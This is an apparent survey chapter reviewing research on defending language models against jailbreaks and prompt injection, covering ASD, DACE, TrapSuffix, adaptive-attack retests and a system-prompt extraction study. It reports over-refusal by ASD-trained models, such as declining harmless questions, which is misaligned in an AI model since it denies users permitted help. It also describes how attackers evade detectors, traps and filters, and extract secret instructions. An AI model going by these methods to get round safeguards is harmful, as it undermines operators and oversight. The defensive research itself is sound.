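Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) takes advantage of the fact that a safety-trained model usually refuses a harmful request when nobody has disguised it. The *student* is the model reading the attacked request, and the *teacher* is a frozen copy of the same model reading the original. Each round has five steps:

1. Attack the current model on 100 harmful requests, using GCG, PAIR and three other text attacks, and keep the attacks that work. This takes about 228,000 attempts.
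2. Have the student answer the attacked requests.
3. Run the teacher over each answer that a judge model considers harmful. The teacher writes nothing, but at every token it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Make the updated model the student and teacher for the next round.

With p as the student's probabilities and q as the teacher's, the loss at one position is

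sum over tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Suppose the student has written "Sure, here is". It gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that continues the harmful answer and 0.1 to one that begins a refusal, while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.9 · log 9 − 0.1 · log 9, or 1.76. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.04. Training on a stock refusal could not have provided this correction, because a stock refusal does not contain the words "Sure, here is".

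The program also applies the same loss to harmless prompts, giving the student and teacher the same text. This keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts close to those it gave at the start of the round.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that, after any given opening, the student's probability of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2), where K is the expected sum of the losses over the rest of the answer. If the teacher would refuse 95% of the time and K is 0.02, the student must refuse at least 85% of the time. But the bound is useful only when K is very small. A loss of 1.76 at a single token widens the margin to 94 percentage points. The bound also doesn't ensure refusal if the teacher itself would continue the harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore told the teacher in an extra instruction that the request was harmful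 and that it must refuse.

### Results and needless refusals

The test used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, none of which were in the training set. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded, and some attacks made 1,000 or more attempts per request. The comparison included DAT and, on Llama, two other trained defenses, Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) and Circuit Breakers. LAT attacks the model's internal activations during training, while Circuit Breakers trains the model to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers. In the table, "any attack" combines GCG, PAIR, two other attacks and repeated sampling of the plain request. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered.

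| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | MMLU | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 91% | 92% | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| | DAT | 6% | 35% | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| | ASD | 0% | 3% | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| | DAT, then ASD | 0% | 0% | 1% | 75.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 59% | 70% | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| | DAT | 2% | 38% | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| | LAT | 11% | 56% | 96% | 61.9% | 52.8% |
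| | Circuit Breakers | 0% | 48% | 98% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| | ASD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

ASD had the lowest overall attack success rate of the single methods on both models, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point. Its lead over DAT on Qwen comes mostly from the PAIR attack. DAT's developers had measured a 0% success rate for PAIR on the same model, and 18% for any attack, so the size of the lead depends on how strong the tester's version of PAIR is.

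The 8% result on Llama is probably optimistic. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest overall success rate on the test requests. The rate was 14% after round nine and 16% after round ten.

How well ASD recovered from a harmful opening also varied between models. With eight forced tokens, ASD refused more often than DAT on Qwen, but on Llama it refused explicitly in only 6% of cases, versus 16% for DAT. On Llama, ASD and DAT each gave harmful help in 9% of cases. Better recovery alone therefore doesn't explain ASD's better overall result on Llama.

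Needless refusals are ASD's largest drawback, and they don't show up in MMLU scores. After ASD, Qwen properly answered fewer than a third of XSTest's harmless questions. It refused 92% of the questions asking for definitions, up from none before, and 68% of the questions that used a word like "kill" in a harmless sense. Some of these refusals still contained an answer. In one, the model called it inappropriate to terminate a Python process and then gave the commands for doing so.

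Adding harmless prompts to the training helps the model answer more harmless questions, but not all of them. In a one-round test on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of harmless questions when trained with these prompts and none when trained without them. The same test included a model given ordinary training on the teacher's written refusals. After three rounds, that model had an overall attack success rate of 2% but answered only 3.6% of harmless questions.

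ASD's final Llama model achieves a much better balance, with 8% and 44.0%, but self-distillation may not account for all of the improvement. For that model, Akhondzadeh and colleagues also lowered the learning rate and replaced half of the harmless prompts with ones that resemble harmful requests. They did not make these changes to ordinary refusal training.

### What diverse attacks add: DACE

ASD relies on a fixed collection of attack methods. In *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a second language model invents the attacks and learns alongside the defender. The paper identifies two ways such training can go wrong. The attacker may settle on a few attacks that work, and the defender may forget how to resist earlier attacks once the attacker moves on.

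To keep the attacks varied, they divided them into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as role play or slang, which makes 120 cells. The attacker names a cell, rewrites a request to fit it and earns a bonus of

(gain in evenness from this attack) / (largest gain any one attack could bring)

Evenness is the entropy of the successful attacks' distribution over the grid. An attack in the emptiest cell gets the full bonus, while one in a crowded cell gets little or nothing. Failed attacks get half as much. Dividing by the largest possible gain keeps the bonus from shrinking as the collection grows.

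To prevent forgetting, the program stores successful attacks and retests the defender on them. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated threat is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack with one success starts with an estimated success rate of 0.67, which drops to 0.5 after one failed retest. Old results gradually lose weight because training has since changed the defender. The program favors attacks with high estimates but also retests some whose estimates are uncertain. Each training batch for the defender contains 64 new attacks and 32 stored ones.

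Yu and colleagues removed each part in turn in experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The baseline is MAGIC, an earlier method that trains an attacker and defender together without either part. The last column shows how often attacks saved around step 100 of training still worked on the final defender.

| Version | ASR on WildJailbreak | Grid cells filled | Early attacks that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
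| MAGIC | 19.8% | – | – |
| DACE without the diversity bonus | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
| DACE without stored attacks | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% |

Without the bonus, the attacker used only about a third of the grid. Without stored attacks, its attacks stayed varied, but the defender became more than three times as vulnerable to early attacks. The two parts therefore seem to solve different problems. Giving MAGIC's attacker the grid without the bonus lowered the attack success rate only from 19.8% to 19.3%, so a list of strategies is of little use without a bonus for exploring it.

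The 6.8% is misleading because the judge was the same model that had supplied the rewards during training. The rate was 25.7% with each of two independent judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o. MAGIC's rate was 46.7% with WildGuard but 26.2% with GPT-4o, so the methods barely differ on this benchmark when GPT-4o is the judge. Yu and colleagues did not rerun the ablation with independent judges, so it is unclear how much of the bonus's apparent benefit would remain.

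Better evidence comes from automated attacks that were not used in training. With GPT-4o as the judge, PAIR succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17.8% of requests with DACE and 25.3% with MAGIC. For AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies, the rates were 42.8% and 54.7%. For GCG they were almost the same, at 10.3% and 11.3%. Variety seems to help most against attacks that rephrase the request, and rephrasing is what the grid describes. Attacks spread over several conversation turns still succeeded on 79.1% of requests with DACE, compared with 85.4% with MAGIC and 94.9% with no defense.

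DACE also avoided most needless refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 94.0% of XSTest's harmless questions both before and after training, or 90.4% both times with GPT-4o as the judge. Half of the training requests were harmless, and the attacker also earned a reward for rewriting a harmless request so that the defender refused it. The defender therefore practiced on the borderline queries that ASD handles badly. However, DACE's defender lets through many more attacks than ASD's appears to, and a less strict model is less likely to refuse harmless questions. The two groups used different models and judges, so their results don't show which method better balances blocking attacks with answering harmless questions.

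### Compute, by-products and the missing off switch

Adversarial training takes more computation than optimizing most defensive inputs. A training run by Fu and colleagues took 9 to 20 hours, compared with a few hours or less for RPO and DefensiveTokens. Yu and colleagues trained on eight A100 processors, and retesting stored attacks increased the number of answers generated per round by about 25%. The training has to be repeated for each new version of the model, but it avoids the extra tokens that a defensive input adds to every query, which may make it worthwhile for a busy service.

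Training an attacker also creates a tool that works on other models. Yu and colleagues tested DACE's trained attacker against an untrained one within AutoDAN-Turbo. The trained attacker raised the attack success rate from 6.9% to 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 10.0% to 20.9% on GPT-5.5. They withheld its weights for this reason.

Finally, a trained defense can't be switched off the way DefensiveTokens can. This matters more for ASD than for DACE, because ASD causes many more needless refusals. The provider could also offer the original model, but would then have to run two sets of weights.

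That limitation is partly a design choice, because ASD trains a small add-on to the weights and merges it into the model after each round. During a round, the teacher is the model with the add-on disabled. A provider that saved the add-ons separately could in principle disable them for selected queries, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test this.

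## Traps for suffix searches: TrapSuffix

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks that the developer has already found. A developer can also alter the model to misdirect an attacker's search. The idea comes from honeypots, decoy systems that security teams set up to lure intruders into revealing themselves. In a neural network, the decoy is a weakness that the developer plants and makes easier to find than the natural ones.

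*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreak suffixes. The method is called Snare in the paper's title but TrapSuffix in its text. A short round of fine-tuning is meant to make the attacker's search either fail or find a suffix containing tokens that the operator can recognize.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planted decoys called trapdoors in image classifiers. For each label t that they wanted to protect, they chose a faint pattern Δ, such as a few small squares of random noise, and trained the classifier to minimize

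−log p(correct label | x) − λ · log p(t | x + Δ)

The first term keeps the classifier accurate. The second, with weight λ, trains it to assign label t to any picture x with the pattern added. An attacker searching for a small change that produces t will then tend to find something similar to the pattern. To catch such attacks, Shan and colleagues recorded the average internal activations for pictures with the pattern and flagged any input with very similar activations.

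This worked well against ordinary attacks. With every label protected, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial images on four datasets, while also flagging 5% of normal images. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. Adversarial images made on a clean copy of the model fooled the version with trapdoors at most 3% of the time.

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) did the same for text classifiers, planting trap words to catch searches for a short phrase that changes the label of any text it is added to. The detector caught up to 99% of these attacks and usually flagged less than 2% of ordinary text. Chatbots are harder to protect this way because they have no fixed list of labels.

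### Planting the traps

TrapSuffix uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on has at most about 0.1% as many parameters as the model and takes up 10 to 50 MB.

Du and colleagues first chose 100 traps made of tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. For example, the vocabularies of Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B have one token for "String" after a space and another for "String" without one, and the second is much rarer in ordinary prose. They then alternated training between ordinary instructions, which preserve the model's usefulness, and harmful requests followed by a trap.

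Four loss terms apply to the harmful requests. Two of them change how suffixes rank by the attacker's loss, so that a suffix with a trap looks better than similar suffixes without one. A third term targets the gradient scores that GCG uses to draw up its shortlist, where lower is better. With G as this score, the third term is

max(0, G(trap token) − lowest G among the other tokens + 0.19)

Suppose the trap token has a score of −0.3 and the best other token has a score of −0.5. The term is then −0.3 + 0.5 + 0.19, or 0.39. It reaches zero only when the trap token's score is at least 0.19 below every other token's, which would put the trap token at the top of GCG's shortlist.

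The fourth term exploits the way some attacks decide when to stop. AutoDAN, for example, ends its search once the answer no longer contains a stock refusal phrase. Du and colleagues therefore trained the model to answer a harmful request with harmless text that isn't a refusal whenever a trap is present:

max(0, loss of harmless answer − loss of harmful answer + 0.95)

Here the weakness of refusal-phrase checks works in the defender's favor.

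### Tracing a suffix

The tracing step does not use the model at all. It computes

score = (trap tokens in the prompt) / (all tokens in the prompt)

and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for text from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. This came out as zero for all three models they tested, so a single trap token is enough to flag a prompt. The check takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

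The paper does not report how often the check flags honest users. A threshold at the 80th percentile allows up to a fifth of ordinary text to exceed it. For Vicuna-13B, the score at the 90th percentile was 0.01, so the check would flag at least a tenth of the Alpaca samples. False alarms should be less common on the other two models, whose scores rounded to zero even at that percentile. But Alpaca is mostly prose, and "String" without a space before it is common in program code, so a coding assistant could have more false alarms.

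The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of attacks that the attacker's software wrongly counts as successful. For AutoDAN, it was 100% on Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B and 96% on Vicuna-13B. A high rate is good for the defender because each false positive is a search that stopped with a harmless answer.

### Results on three models

Du and colleagues tested TrapSuffix against five attacks on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The attacks were GCG; AutoDAN, which improves prompts with a genetic algorithm; Probe, a faster version of GCG; JSAA, which tries random changes to a suffix; and Transfer, which looks for suffixes that also work on other models. TrapSuffix lowered the average ASR from 58.6% to 1.0% on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33.0% to 0.2% on LLaMA-3-8B and from 68.4% to 2.0% on Vicuna-13B.

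These rates exclude every jailbreak that the tracing step flagged, even when the model gave a fully harmful answer. The table shows how many attempts produced harmful answers, out of 300 per attack across the three models.

| Attack | No defense | TrapSuffix | Traced | Not traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Probe | 91 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Transfer | 208 | 91 | 91 | 0 |
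| JSAA | 256 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 800 | 124 | 109 | 15 |

With TrapSuffix, the model gave a harmful answer in about 8% of attempts, compared with 53% without it. An operator gets the 1% average that the paper reports only by blocking flagged prompts, along with any honest ones that contain a trap token. (The paper's conclusion gives the average as 0.01%, but the figure in its results is 0.01, or 1%.)

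The paper reports that its check traced 109 of 124 jailbreaks (87.9%), but 91 of those 109 came from the transfer attack. It traced only 18 of the 33 jailbreaks (55%) from the other four attacks.

Two features of the test probably make the results look better than they would be in practice. The harmful requests used in training also came from JailbreakBench, and Du and colleagues do not describe setting any aside for testing. An answer counted as harmful only if the judge, GPT-4o, gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores. One that contained prohibited content but did not fully carry out the request would get a four and count as safe.

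Separate guard models did as well as TrapSuffix. WildGuard, which checks the prompt before the model answers, held the average ASR below 1%. But it needed about 29,000 MB of memory and added 2.3 seconds per query, so TrapSuffix's advantage is its low memory use and latency.

TrapSuffix's effect on ordinary use is hard to judge from the paper's three benchmarks. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.7 on LLaMA-3-8B and 4.2 on Vicuna-13B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 82.6% to 78.4%, while Vicuna-13B rose from 8.8% to 26.2%. Random guessing on four-choice questions would score about 25%, so Vicuna-13B's original 8.8% probably reflects a problem with answer formatting. Du and colleagues did not measure needless refusals or conversation quality.

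### The attacker's loss during the search

If the traps work as intended, the attacker's loss should fall quickly at first and then stall as the search settles on a decoy. Du and colleagues observed this pattern on LLaMA-3-8B. On all three models, the loss in GCG and Probe searches fell to a smaller fraction of its starting value with the defense than without it.

That result is surprising for a defense, since a lower loss favors the attacker. But the paper's appendix reports that GCG's loss stayed higher than on the undefended model in every version of the defense with one term removed. Both findings can be true if the defended model starts from a higher loss. For example, if the loss falls from 4.0 to 1.6 on the defended model and from 2.0 to 1.0 on the undefended one, the defended model ends at 40% of its starting loss and the undefended one at 50%, but the defended model's loss is still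 higher. In that case, the fine-tuning may have just made the model harder to attack from the start.

Other results also suggest that the traps are not the main reason the attacks fail. In a test on 25 requests, GCG succeeded on four without a defense and on none with TrapSuffix. Only six of the 25 suffixes found against the defended model contained a trap. GCG also failed on all 25 requests when Du and colleagues removed any one or two of the four trap terms. But removing terms made traps appear less often, so the terms do seem to steer the search. Finding out what stops the attacks would require comparing TrapSuffix with the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or refusals.

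The fine-tuning also had mixed effects on attacks against other models. When the Transfer attack optimized suffixes on LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuning that model reduced their success rate on four other open models from 20.8% to 8.0%. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the source, fine-tuning raised the rate from 10.0% to 14.5%, and on one target, Yi-1.5-9B, from 25% to 51%. A developer who releases a model with traps could therefore make some attacks on other developers' models more effective.

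### Attackers who know about the traps

Du and colleagues tested attackers who knew some or all of the traps, but only with GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B. In one test, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the traps and avoided them. None of the attacks on 25 requests succeeded, even when the attacker avoided every trap. In another, the attacker knew all the traps and searched for up to 4,000 rounds instead of the usual 500. Again, none succeeded, although the average loss was still falling, from 1.19 after 1,000 rounds to 0.95 after 4,000.

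These tests are a weak challenge. Du and colleagues ran GCG with 64 candidates per round, whereas the original version used 512, and their version succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended Qwen-2.5-7B. JSAA succeeded on 94% and Transfer on 89%, but they did not adapt either attack to the defense. With only 25 requests, a true success rate of around 10% could still produce zero successes. The attacker only avoided certain tokens or searched for longer, and did not change the search objective to counter the fine-tuning.

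Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, searched for images that would both fool the classifier and look normal to the detector. This cut the detection rate of the basic trapdoor defense to 0%, even when the detector was allowed to flag 10% of normal images. The work took two and a half hours. A version of the attack also worked without knowledge of the trapdoor's exact signature. Shan and colleagues had already tried and failed with an attack that had the same objective as Carlini's first attempt. Carlini could not explain why the results differed, but the difference shows that a defender's own failed attack is poor evidence that a defense is secure.

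Shan and colleagues then made the detector check a random selection of neurons, which reduced the success of such attacks to about 40% on images of handwritten digits. But *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) tested the randomized version on CIFAR-10 and raised the attack success rate from the 2% originally reported to 100%.

The trap words in text classifiers had the same problem. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) searched for phrases that would change the label while keeping the text's internal features close to those of ordinary text. For one type of classifier on movie reviews, the detection rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 0.7%.

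TrapSuffix's tracing step is easier to avoid than these detectors because it looks for particular tokens instead of a pattern of activations. Against an informed attacker, the defense therefore depends on the model resisting suffixes that contain no traps. Nobody has yet shown that the model can resist such suffixes when they come from a strong search.

### Jailbreaks that need no search

Du and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that repeatedly improve a suffix, and they did not test handwritten jailbreaks. TrapSuffix can work even when an attack's text reads naturally. AutoDAN's prompts were fluent enough that a perplexity filter stopped none of them, but with TrapSuffix the attack got four harmful answers instead of 139. AutoDAN still searches against the model, so a trap can divert it. Someone who pastes in a role-play story runs no such search, and the story is unlikely to contain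 a trap token unless it includes code.

The fine-tuning might still help a little against handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes that the Transfer attack optimized on the original models never worked on the defended versions, even though the attack ran no search on the defended models. However, such suffixes depend more closely on the exact weights than a persuasive story does. None of the four trap terms trains the model to refuse, so there is little reason to expect much protection.

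A decoy placed in the model's answer could cover more kinds of attack than one placed in the attacker's search. Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, trained models to prefer useless instructions over accurate ones if their safeguards fail. On Qwen3-8B, this made jailbreaks slightly less successful, and human raters found the resulting answers less usable. In one example, four automated judges labeled a nonsensical answer harmful, but a human did not. An attacker who relies on such judges could count nonsense as a success, much as AutoDAN does when a refusal phrase disappears from the answer.

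## How defensive inputs fare against attackers who know them

Developers usually test their own defenses, and they are rarely the most determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defenses. RPO was the only optimized defensive input among them. On HarmBench, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and a gradient attack 96%.

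### Four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes text, scores the model's response, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to produce the next ones. The four families of attacks differ mainly in how they produce new attempts.

The gradient attack, GCG, needs access to the model's weights and was used only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes an attack, receives the response and its score, and revises the text over five rounds. Each request gets 32 such sessions, or 160 attempts, and training then updates the attacker model's weights to favor what worked. The attacker model also receives the method section of the paper that introduced the defense.

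The third family, evolutionary search, needs only the system's outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, another model rates the results from 1 to 10, and the search stops after at most 800 queries. The fourth is human attackers, who competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organizers did not tell them that a defense might be in place.

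### Why RPO's own tests looked better

In the adaptive tests that Zhou and colleagues ran on RPO using JailbreakBench, no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time. The retest used HarmBench, where RPO had always done worse. Even with RPO's suffix in place, AutoDAN succeeded on 59.5% of HarmBench requests to Vicuna-13B, although nobody had adapted the attack to the suffix. The retest's appendices describe its set-up but do not name the model that RPO was protecting. The retest's 98% success rate would be much less surprising on Vicuna-13B than on Llama-2-7B, where HarmBench's attacks succeeded an average of 3.2% of the time with the suffix.

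The scoring also differed. Nasr and colleagues combined a safety score from HarmBench's classifier with the probability the model assigned to the target harmful text, and counted the best of the five attempts in a session. Because the attacker was trained to improve this score, some of its successes may be answers that fooled the classifier. They saw this kind of exploiting of the score in their test of StruQ, where the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times. But false successes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if half of the successful attacks on RPO were false, the success rate would still be 49%.

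The gradient result is the most revealing because both groups used GCG. The attack succeeded at most 1% of the time for Zhou and colleagues and 96% of the time in the retest. Zhou and colleagues' version had barely worked on Llama-2-7B even without a defense. Differences in models and requests may explain part of the gap, but a report that a defense "resists GCG" means little without evidence that the attack was strong.

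Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that RPO does not usually make a model fully robust, and that publishing it might lead others to develop attacks that break it.

### The cost of choosing first

An operator has to choose a defensive input before seeing the attack. To show why this matters, the invented example below gives the success rates of three attacks against two suffixes.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average of 1 and 2 | Highest |
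|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 2% | 5% | 90% | 3.5% | 90% |
| Suffix B | 10% | 12% | 40% | 11% | 40% |

A developer who knows only the first two attacks will choose suffix A, which looks about three times as safe. An attacker who can try all three will use the third and succeed 90% of the time. Against that attacker, suffix B is better. The right score for a suffix d is therefore

maximum over attacks a of ASR(a, d)

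and the developer should choose the suffix with the lowest maximum.

If the operator could see each attack before choosing a suffix, it would use A against the first two and B against the third, for rates of 2%, 5% and 40%. Because it must choose first, it uses B against all three, accepting 10% and 12% on the weaker attacks to avoid 90% on the strongest.

Attackers can break more requests by switching attacks between requests. If the three attacks work on different requests, together they could break up to 97% of requests with suffix A and 62% with suffix B.

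RPO's search already selects the strongest attack for each request, but it chooses from only three kinds of jailbreak. The retest added an attacker that wasn't among them.

### Defenses trained into the weights

Defenses that change the model's weights were also vulnerable to attackers who knew them. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers in 100% of HarmBench attempts and consistently got past StruQ. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection. Evolutionary search succeeded against it in 96% of scenarios on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, and half of the successful searches needed 37 queries or fewer.

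Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training against fixed or weak attacks. They note that, for image classifiers, only training that generates new attacks as the model changes has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. ASD and DACE do generate new attacks during training, but neither was among the 12 defenses retested, so the results don't show how well they would resist attackers who know them.

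A later method did much better against one strong attacker. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection with a teacher similar to ASD's. The model answers an input that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that answer while reading the same input without the injection. The feedback for a token is

log p(token | clean input, original model) − log p(token | attacked input, current model)

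Suppose the current model gives a useful token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The feedback for that token is log(0.6/0.3), or +0.69. If the current model gives a token that obeys the injection a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the feedback is −3.9. A single answer can therefore get positive feedback for the part that does the user's task and negative feedback for the part that obeys the attacker.

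*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that trains a separate attacker model against each defense. In tests of SecOPD, this attack succeeded on 97.9% of examples without a defense, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign's training and 9.0% with SecOPD. It succeeded on 61.2% with a version of SecOPD trained with one reward for each whole answer.

This is a large improvement, but the defense's own developers ran the tests. On AgentDojo, they used a fixed attack and reported that it succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign had also looked safe against a fixed attack on that benchmark before Nasr and colleagues searched for stronger attacks.

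### Handwritten prompts and detectors

The AgentDojo tests also covered two handwritten defensive prompts. Spotlighting marks external data so the model can distinguish it from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data. The other defenses in the table are detectors, which look for attacks and block them. The fixed attack is a template from the benchmark. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

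| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
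| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, whereas the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who ran only the fixed attack might have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defense.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that handwritten prompts make models no more robust. That fits the results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This difference of about 22 of 80 scenarios is probably too large to be chance alone. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

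The MELON defense runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls in both runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about this check. When it was given MELON's full design, it found attacks that made the model behave differently in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

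### A filter outside the model

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompts, but found one defense that withstood the attacks. They work at the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells AI security testing. They put three secrets, such as a login token, into the instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters off. An attacker running on the same model then posed as a user and tried to extract them. Unlike in the prompt injection tests by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker talked to the model directly instead of hiding instructions in data.

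The attacker sent ten messages per round and developed the most successful ones further. Each secret in an answer added 0.3 to a leak score, and the chatbot's name and copied phrases added smaller amounts. Deep and colleagues classed scores of at least 0.9 as critical. With no defense, the chatbot revealed everything by round nine. The table shows how long the other eight configurations lasted.

| Defense | First critical leak |
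|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Round 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | Round 84 |
| Declaring the instructions a higher priority | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| All defenses except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 rounds |
| All defenses together | None in 500 rounds |

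The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the chatbot's instructions. In six runs of 5,000 attacks each, three with the filter alone and three with every defense, Deep and colleagues found no leaks. (They give the total as 15,000, which is the number for each configuration.)

That perfect record shows that the filter stops exact copies, but not that the secrets were safe, because the leak score also looks for exact text from the instructions. A secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter would get past the filter and still score zero. The attacker developed only messages with high scores, so its search was not directed toward such leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the score can miss encoded or paraphrased secrets.

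The filter also works only if the operator knows exactly what to block. An operator can specify a login token but not every form of harmful advice, which can be worded in countless ways, so this kind of output filter can't replace a defensive input against jailbreaks.

None of the nine configurations included an optimized defensive input, but the results for handwritten rules show that short tests can make a defense look stronger than it is. Putting security rules at both ends of the prompt looked nearly perfect after 25 rounds, with a worst leak score of 0.05. By round 277, the score had reached 0.95.

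### What defenders can reply

Many attackers reuse published attacks, and some defenses stop these attacks. MELON and PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero, and DefensiveTokens stopped nearly all handwritten injections in several tests. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Spotlighting, however, barely affected even the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so defenders can't assume that a given defense will stop published attacks.

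A defense can also make attacks harder without stopping them. In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. At those rates, a competitor would need about 250 attempts on average to succeed, instead of nine. But each defense faced only one scenario in the competition, and the results varied widely. MELON did not reduce the success rate on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, and submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%).

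Defenders could also fairly object that a day on a cluster of graphics processors is too severe a test of RPO for an ordinary chatbot. Both attacks on RPO needed the model's weights or probabilities, and Nasr and colleagues did not try evolutionary search or human attackers against it. An outsider with only a chat window might have much less success. But many of the other defenses took little effort to break. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed 14 queries or fewer against spotlighting, and 46 or fewer against PIGuard.

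Layering defenses helps to some extent. Deep and colleagues found that 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something when every defense except the output filter was active, but the worst score was 0.10. A single secret in plain text would have added 0.3, so none appeared. Each of those defenses had failed badly alone. In the AgentDojo tests, adding PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign lowered the search's success rate from 96% to 64%, but it also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 73% to 38%.

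A better layer of defense may be one that the attacker's text cannot influence. Some agents plan all their actions before reading any outside data, so an injected instruction cannot add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left such agents out because most of their attacks were certain to fail. But these agents cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read.

### What a convincing test would contain

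An adaptive attack can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defenses whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests. More recently, Peng and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign's version of Qwen3.6-27B. A basic attack succeeded on 5.5% of examples, while the other, PISmith, succeeded on 94.0%.

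A test should therefore start by showing that the attack works well without the defense. The tester should then adapt the attack's objective to the defense and keep searching until more effort brings little improvement. It should use several kinds of attack, including human attackers, and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. In 29 scenarios from the AgentDojo tests, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human succeeded in every scenario. (This comparison favors the humans, because it treats all the competitors as a single attacker.)

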